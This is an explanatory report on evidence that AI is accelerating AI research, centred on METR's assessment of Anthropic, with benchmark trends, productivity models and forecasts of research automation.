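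Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. In 129 such cases, the best model's suggestion won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, however, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, Claude would make the better choice overall only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions were wrong turns. The improvement since November is evidence that the models' judgement can get better, although the test relied on a copy of Claude as the judge.

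Developers might be able to use reviews written by AI to teach AI researchers better judgement. The reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected were mostly negative and raised many of the right objections. Both papers were bad, though, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The reviewers also listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* objects more generally that automated researchers can't evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand. This objection is stronger for fields such as medicine than for AI research, where a falling error rate is often good enough evidence of success.

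Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research enormously even if it lacks good judgement. It estimates that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. If setting the direction takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast, provided the company has enough computing power for the experiments. METR agrees that AI could greatly accelerate progress while people still choose the direction, and criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this. The calculation is weak because setting a good direction may take more time when there are 20 times as many results to interpret. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

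Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic thinks that most of it is incremental and that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. That may describe how researchers spend their time, but a small share of the work can produce a large share of the progress. The transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

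## Whether AI progress has accelerated because of AI

AI could do much of a laboratory's research without making its models improve any faster, for instance if most of the extra code and experiments were of no use. The best evidence that AI has accelerated progress comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

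### What METR found

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

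The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and then 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models.

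METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times its old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

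AI has accelerated AI progress mainly by helping people rather than by working alone. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR also saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

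METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding would be very important if it were secure, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information arrived, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

METR had not expected these results. It had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

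### How secure the doubling is

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public can see the AECI estimate but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to take the 80 per cent figure almost entirely on trust. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The people who did the work also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

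Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Both facts are reasons to want the missing evidence, though neither shows that the estimate is wrong.

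The published evidence supports a wide range of answers. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other laboratories. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The figure may be lower with other companies' models because Anthropic was partly catching up. Suppose the world's best models improve by a steady 15 points a year. One company starts level with them in March 2024, falls five points behind by October 2025, and draws level again a year later. Its rate of improvement rises from about 12 points a year to 20, an acceleration of 1.7 times, although the frontier has not sped up. One reason METR gives for why it might have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually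 slow.

A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, during the year METR measured. If a company's scores usually rise by 15 points a year but also jump once by eight points, that year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount, even if progress then continues at its old speed. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits well, but only together with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which is still an acceleration but smaller than 1.9 times.

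AECI also measures tasks with clear answers, so it would exaggerate overall progress if models have improved much less at work that is hard to grade. But METR also saw evidence that AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had increased further very recently.

Staff estimates are higher but much less reliable. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

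The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but a doubling is less certain. Outsiders have very little evidence to judge how much of any acceleration AI caused.

### What public models show

Benchmark progress had already accelerated once, for a different reason. Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In a broader analysis, it fitted several kinds of curve to four public measures and found that three had accelerated, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

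AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused that acceleration, because AI was still slowing down experienced programmers in METR's first trial in early 2025. A new method invented by people can evidently make scores rise almost twice as fast. Most of METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, comes after reasoning models arrived, so their arrival alone doesn't explain the newer acceleration at Anthropic. But another human discovery could have had a similar effect.

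Progress among the best public models has not clearly sped up again. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. This fits Naam's September argument that the rate of AI progress had not risen.

METR's assessment weakens Naam's argument without refuting it. Naam relied on public data, and a company's unreleased models can be well ahead of the ones it sells. He can no longer safely infer from steady public progress that nothing has changed inside the laboratories. But METR studied only one company, and the figure that includes other laboratories, 1.4, is much closer to his position than 1.9. In his November post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam acknowledges METR's finding but says that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up.

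Naam also cites Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists would count the money spent on running these systems as an input, but any progress that results is due to AI.

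Revenue has accelerated too, but it is even harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributes the rise largely to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. An industry's growth can accelerate even if no company's does. If one company with $90 million in revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another with $10 million grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

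### Task lengths on benchmarks and at work

METR's time horizons can't show whether progress accelerated during 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

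The older trend appears to be solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would not change the doubling time if it affected every task equally, but it would if it grew with task difficulty. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could cause an error of the second kind.

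According to Naam, each five-point rise in ECI has corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If the same held for AECI, the increase from 15 to 29 points a year would mean that the horizon of Anthropic's models was doubling every two months instead of every four. METR would need much longer tasks to check this.

Naam thinks benchmarks are the wrong evidence. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the companies. From these data, he calculates that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long.

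Such a large gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of many hours can do a researcher's job. But it is weak evidence about acceleration, because a horizon that was always 33 times too long would still double at the right speed. Naam's comparison of growth rates is more relevant. He found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks imply. However, this is only four months of data from one company, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the success rate. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it has published less.

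### Discoveries outside the AI companies

If AI can speed up research, discoveries should be arriving faster in fields where many people use it. In an August 2026 note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked for changes of pace since January and got very different results for software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms.

| Field | What METR found | Main difficulty in interpreting it |
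|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 39 by early August, against 6 in all of 2025 | Many new finds are minor, and people are spending much more on the search |
| Mathematics | Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | A count of papers doesn't measure their value |
| Algorithms | None of seven long-running series clearly sped up | AI companies may be keeping discoveries secret |

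The increase in disclosed vulnerabilities is large even after allowing for their severity. In the first half of 2026, the cURL file-transfer project disclosed vulnerabilities at about eight times the 2025 rate, and a smaller share of them were of low severity. But the security company VulnCheck counted only 10 per cent more exploited vulnerabilities in that half-year than in the previous six months, compared with 45 per cent more vulnerabilities overall, although exploitation often comes months or years later.

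In mathematics, people using AI had solved or partly solved three problems from well-known lists by August. In a note, METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration. The note came out before OpenAI said it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, which would strengthen the case.

Algorithms matter most here because a software explosion would consist of better algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up, and only one change is credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by 23 per cent, but people had made gains of that size before. In the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, METR counted five contributions from AI, which together accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

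METR finds this puzzling and suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve chess programs. Yet the AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had used a lot of computation on the language-model contest and achieved little. Secrecy is a better explanation for AI research, since companies have strong reasons to hide a more efficient training method. Anthropic also limits how well its Fable 5 model helps the public develop frontier language models.

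Public algorithms are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic. They do suggest that access to a strong model isn't enough to speed up algorithmic research, and that any acceleration there probably also depends on Anthropic's computing power, staff or unreleased models.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling is much more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. She estimates that they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

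AI research depends on experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. In her model, quadrupling labour doubles research effort if compute follows its usual trend, so speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and maintaining the pace then takes more and more work.

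Cotra compares this tenfold gain to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine extra people for every researcher would achieve less, because a large team wastes effort on coordination and duplicated work. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched the gain by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

The answer depends heavily on the acceleration she starts with. The table shows the results of applying her method to several of METR's estimates. These calculations assume that training compute accounted for half of the earlier progress, and they leave out her adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

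| Overall pace, compared with before | Necessary pace of algorithmic progress | Necessary labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2.9× | 4.8× | 23× |

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But the match depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. A two- to threefold speed-up of algorithmic progress would take 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour if labour had two-thirds of the weight, and 8 to 27 times as much if it had one-third. METR also regards the staff figures as very weak evidence, so they add little support to her estimate.

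Her argument does explain how very large gains for individuals could produce a modest gain for the company. Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the expected progress is far less than 12-fold.

### Why a doubled pace need not keep rising

Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in staff or chips, so a doubled pace alone is not enough. Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the year METR studied, although METR found that it grew no faster than before. The assessment therefore doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed supply of compute.

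AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at its new speed. Suppose that algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Progress three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range, would mean a 27-fold gain in efficiency every year. If returns to research stayed the same, effort would also have to grow 27-fold a year. More staff and chips would supply a threefold increase, and better AI would have to supply the remaining ninefold. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

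Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He asks how much METR's findings should change people's minds about each stage. He thinks the first is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have greatly increased the amount of useful labour.

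He has changed his mind less about the second stage, where limited compute for experiments might slow progress. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute increases too. But researchers could still reach a limit later, and many improvements might appear only in larger models.

How much METR's findings rule out depends on which of its estimates is right. If research effort is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, unlimited labour can at most double it. The table shows that an overall acceleration of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast, which is impossible under that model. An overall acceleration of 1.4 requires them to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which the model allows.

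Davidson changes his view of the third stage only a little. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains models on their own attempts at problems. This made gains easier to find for a given amount of effort. He points out that this stage matters more to anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration, because if extra labour from AI didn't speed up progress, something else made each unit of effort more productive.

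The two informal staff polls allow a rough check on the loop's strength. Employees reported about a sixfold gain in productivity with Claude Mythos 5 and a 12-fold gain a few months later with a newer model. If the interval was four months, a trend of 29 points a year would have added about ten points, so each point corresponded to a productivity increase of about 7 per cent. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only if each point increases research effort by about 15 per cent. The polls are too informal to be conclusive, but even Anthropic's highest figures are not enough by themselves to put the loop above that threshold.

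### Anthropic's threshold and the forecasts

Anthropic defines a dangerous acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing extreme risks. By Cotra's account, the July 2026 version sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In the document it filed before selling shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

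Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate of about 1.9 supports her, since it is close to 2 and the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. But the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline is an average over 19 months. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for part of the period, its present pace would be less than twice its fastest earlier rate.

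METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands under its policy.

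Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from the same findings. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year, and thezvi writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. These extrapolations are fragile because they depend on a short, steep stretch of data. For example, a 12-fold gain in staff-reported productivity would become 96-fold in a year if it kept doubling every four months, but that trend is based on two informal polls.

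Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to. He is only moderately more inclined than before to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. He is still unsure whether one would happen, and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, seems to be. He thinks automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if progress never accelerated further, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

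Other forecasts are slower, but some of them predate the evidence from Anthropic. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's summary. That is four or more years after Todd's date for nearly full automation.

METR also tried to define a much larger acceleration for a panel of forecasters in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It asked whether AI would advance more in some two-year period before 2029 than it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute. Progress would have to average more than three times its 2018–2024 pace for two years. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold year were the first of the two, and its earlier pace were comparable to that of 2018–2024, the second year would need about 4.1 years' worth of progress.
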